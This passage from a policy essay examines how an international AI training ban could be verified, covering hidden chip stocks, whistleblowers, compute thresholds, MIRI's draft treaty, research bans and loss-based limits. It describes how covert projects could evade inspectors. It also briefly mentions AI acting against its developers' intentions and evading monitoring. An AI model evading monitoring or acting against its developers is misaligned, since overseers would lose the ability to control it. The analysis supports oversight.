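| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% |

These figures treat every chip as an H100 and assume the worst case, in which one violator holds all the missing chips. Even after the extra tracing, the public data leave a gap of about 5%, at least 35 times the share the first row permits. Governments could do much better by demanding sales records, tax filings and serial numbers. But the state most likely to hide chips controls its own domestic records. Closing the gap also gets harder as the world's stock grows, because ten times as many chips would make the permissible share ten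 times smaller.

MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters above the registration threshold and move them into declared facilities, and requires it to update its register every 90 days. The register would list each chip's location, type and serial number. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Without that rule, an operator could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. If a tenth of 20 million chips were reported broken each year, and one in a hundred of those reports were false, operators could divert 20,000 working chips a year.

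Scher and colleagues reject the idea of ignoring old chips until new production dwarfs them. In the dispute about relative size, MIRI firmly favors a fixed level.

### How a hidden stock ages

If tracking works, a covert project can't replace its chips, but it could keep using them for longer than the few years that Scher and colleagues give as an AI chip's typical working life. That figure partly reflects commercial choices. Cloud companies retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, and a project with no access to newer chips would keep running the old ones.

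Better methods also make the surviving chips more useful. If a share *d* of the chips fails each year and methods improve by a factor *a*, then:

effective capacity after *t* years = original capacity × [*a* × (1 − *d*)]ᵗ

Capacity falls only if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*. At *a* = 2, more than half the chips would have to fail every year, and at *a* = 1.5, more than a third. The next table starts with 100,000 hidden H100s, which can perform 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Its failure rates are illustrative.

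| Chips lost each year | Still working after five years | Equivalent 100-day run with today's methods, *a* = 1.5 | The same, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59,000 | 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP | 6.6×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20% | 33,000 | 8.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 30% | 17,000 | 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP |

The project becomes more capable in every case, even after losing five-sixths of its hardware. Ageing would help inspectors more if most chips failed at about the same age, or if the project ran out of a spare part that only the manufacturer could supply. But an operator can keep some chips in storage and strip broken servers for parts. So wear alone is unlikely to make a hidden stock of chips harmless within a decade unless progress in methods nearly stops.

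### What people can reveal

Smaller data centers give off weaker technical signs, but people can report a site of any size. Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification that rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes informants and intercepted communications. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. These layers need little preparation, but monitoring devices on and around the chips still need years of development.

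They also say that nobody knows how well these layers work. A whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without getting caught, and any technology that was better at exposing lies could be abused. Intelligence has a long record in arms control, but a government that relies on spies may be unable to show others its evidence.

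The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if each person independently has a chance *p* of revealing the project in a given year:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Scher and colleagues list how many people the leading developers credited on some of their models, which suggests realistic values for *n*.

| People who know | Comparable group | Exposed within a year, *p* = 0.1% | Exposed within a year, *p* = 1% |
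|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A small team using published methods | 2% | 18% |
| 168 | Authors of the Kimi K2 paper | 15% | 82% |
| 559 | Authors of the Llama 3 paper | 43% | 99.6% |
| 3,000 | Workforce at Abilene in July 2025 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody has measured *p*, and people's chances of exposing the project aren't really independent. A government would choose loyal staff, watch them, and tell most of them very little. The builders at a site like Abilene could believe they were working on a bank's data center. But the chance of exposure grows the longer the project runs. At *p* = 0.1%, a team of 168 has a 57% chance of exposure over five years.

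If better methods cut the chips needed for a training run to a sixth, the number of researchers needed need not fall by as much. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who could think of fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge budget for training a frontier model. That scarcity helps intelligence agencies, which could notice if a dozen well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town. This advantage lasts only as long as training a model takes rare skill. A team that copies a published method needs less skill, and AI systems that can do research could replace many of the people who might otherwise reveal the project.

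To raise *p*, MIRI's draft would void secrecy contracts that prevent people from reporting violations, provide confidential reporting channels, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but note that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. There are useful precedents. Nuclear inspectors acted on intelligence from member states in both Iran and North Korea, and a 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

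Human sources are the best way to answer the fifth premise without a new treaty. They would probably expose a large program but might miss a team of twenty.

### From reporting duties to a ban

Two existing laws set thresholds in FLOP, as the proposed treaties do, but they require much less and do not ban any training run, however large. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which its developer must assess and reduce.

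| Rule | Figure | Consequence | H100s for a 100-day run at that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety and reporting duties | 29,000 |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risk | 2,900 |
| MIRI, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above this | 290 |
| MIRI, further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Ban above this | 29 |
| MIRI, medium-sized runs | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor each run | 3 to 290 |

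The laws in California and the EU apply to known companies that sell products, so regulators don't have to search for them. These laws could still help a treaty indirectly. If developers report the compute behind each model and test what it can do, governments learn how much compute a dangerous capability needs, which is the most uncertain number in the forecast. They learn less if a high compute limit leaves more models uncovered. IT之家 reports that lowering the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, and that McCandlish considers this reasonable.

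MIRI's draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Chips count as one group if they share a building, have fast links between them, or work together on one job. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, the chips would take 18 days and five years. Someone with that many unregistered chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold within three weeks but would need years to reach the ban.

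The compute limits have become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues set 10²⁴ FLOP slightly below what it took to train a model near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴. Sixteen months later, the same protection would require a limit of about 2×10²³ FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, or 9×10²² if it has fallen sixfold. To allow for this, the draft would let its technical director lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limit. California and the EU have no equally fast procedure.

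### What registration would cost

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold at that level exempts hobbyists but covers universities, hospitals and small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, a size that could hold 100 H100s. Many have no AI chips, but someone would have to check which ones. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras.

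MIRI's draft agreement would require owners of small clusters to move their chips into larger data centers and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have to be able to reach every declared site, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. This would keep the number of sites manageable, but it wouldn't work for owners who can't let their data leave the building, including intelligence agencies and armed forces. For them the draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits, which Scher and colleagues admit other countries might see as unfair.

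They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those of 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may become quite difficult. The 16-chip rule therefore depends on owners obeying it and sellers reporting their customers. It would stop a company that doesn't want to break the law, but a government could exempt its own secret program.

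Inspectors would have only limited power to check such a program. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to undeclared sites on suspicion) per country each year. In the earlier example of a country with ten hidden data centers, finding them all took 60 visits if each was 10 MW, which would take three years at that limit. If each was 1 MW, finding half of them took 1,505 visits, or 75 years. Inspectors would first need chip records and informants to narrow the list of sites to visit.

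A challenge inspection would also need the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. MIRI's version may be the only one that both governments would sign. A refusal would at least look suspicious, and the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a dangerous project. But a country could still legally delay inspectors.

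### How long registration would last

If the rule worked, it would postpone the problem much longer than searching for buildings would. An unregistered set of 16 H100s can perform about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year. Better chips wouldn't help a violator, because the limit is set in computing capacity and would allow fewer of them. The table shows how long it would be before a year on those 16 chips was enough.

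| Yearly improvement in methods | Capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today | Capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 2× | 9.0 years | 12.3 years |
| 1.5× | 15.3 years | 21.0 years |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a strict registry lasts almost five years longer than finding every 10 MW site that has today's chips, and almost thirteen years longer if the factor is 1.5. The registry lasts until mid-2035 only if the factor is below about 2.1 for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 2.7 for one that takes 10²⁷.

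Counting chips can therefore replace finding buildings for a while. But unless research is restricted to well below its present pace, even a perfect chip registry would probably fail to stop prohibited training runs by the mid-2030s.

### Banning the research that shrinks the run

Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They write that with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, any monitoring regime that wasn't draconian would last at most a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps. According to the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little time to lower the limits after a jump of that size.

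Their draft therefore restricts research that would:

- make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- let developers train outside monitored facilities, for instance across scattered sites;
- develop kinds of AI other than machine learning;
- improve AI chips or the factories that make them.

Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. An international office would decide which restricted projects to ban and which to permit under supervision.

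Inspectors would look for signs of banned research in the medium-sized runs they approve. Developers could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in their training code would suggest banned research. The draft's definition of methods includes choosing and generating training data. That is sensible because much of the recent progress in pretraining came from better data, but it also brings much ordinary work under the rules.

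For the other checks, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate from published author lists that leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and think that only hundreds are critical. Two large intelligence services could follow 5,000 people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

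Governments have restricted ideas before. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they are invented, and another law lets the government order inventors to keep patent applications secret. Nuclear weapons are a favorable case for restricting research because building one also requires rare material. Cryptography is a closer comparison to AI, since anyone with a computer can use it. The United States controlled encryption exports as munitions until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

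Small experiments would be almost impossible to police. The draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, and that much compute is enough for a thousand runs of the size Patel and Han used to compare seven years of public data and model designs. A researcher could look for better data or a better design on a few chips at home, but would need a large run to confirm that an idea still works at 10²⁵ FLOP. A research ban combined with compute limits could therefore suppress the gains that depend on scale but miss many of the others, which fits the earlier rough estimate of 2× or 3× a year under a treaty.

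AI systems make the ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could concentrate on training because existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people use it, which would be much more intrusive. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that models are at least close to that point. Under such an agreement, inspectors would have to tell whether a permitted model on a permitted chip was writing a company's software or developing a better way to train the next model.

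The politically strongest objection to a research ban is that governments would have to monitor scientists who have done nothing wrong, perhaps for decades, to keep the computing power needed for a given capability from falling. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but see no alternative. By the arithmetic above, they are right that a halt lasting into the mid-2030s needs one. Democracies may not accept it, and MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't exist today.

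### Limits on how good a model is

A limit in FLOP needs constant revision because it measures what goes into a model. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring what comes out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Its formula is:

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each correct next token)

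A token is a word or part of a word, and *N* is the number of tokens in the test. Perplexity, the term in the title, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.70 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one-half.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on a loss limit and commit not to cross it until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Because the limit applies to the result, better methods would not make it obsolete the way they do a compute limit. If the limit were 0.70, a developer who could reach it with a tenth of the compute would still have to stop there.

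Such a limit could start to bind very quickly. On the trend that Cotra and Denain report, a fall of 0.1 would have taken OpenAI about four and a half years at the pace before early 2026, but takes less than eight months at the pace since.

Developers can only share a limit on loss if they all measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models have the same total loss on a passage, the one that splits it into more tokens has a lower loss per token, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

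Kaplan's reservations are harder to fix. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists three:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- Developers can cheat almost for free, by adjusting the training so that the loss gets worse and the model doesn't.
- Companies would shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

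*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A safety limit requires an upper bound. Kaplan still wants companies to share their losses, but would add three measurements: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

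Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though a developer could easily spoil the score on a known test deliberately. Letting inspectors choose a secret test would help against crude cheating, but it would do nothing about reinforcement learning.

Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman raises a problem that applies to every limit on finished models, including Kaplan's. Companies could keep inventing better methods while they waited at the limit. If another country then stole the accumulated methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, which also slow the research. The accumulated methods would be just as useful to a covert project, which would face no limit and could apply years of progress in a single run.

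Capability tests can't expose that project, because it would never submit a model, but they could help inspectors decide what size of run to look for. MIRI's draft provides for such tests on the medium-sized models that inspectors approve, partly so that officials can see whether methods are improving despite the ban. If a legal model trained with 10²³ FLOP matched one that had taken 10²⁴ a few years earlier, the limits would be ten times too high, and officials would learn this before a hidden team demonstrated it.
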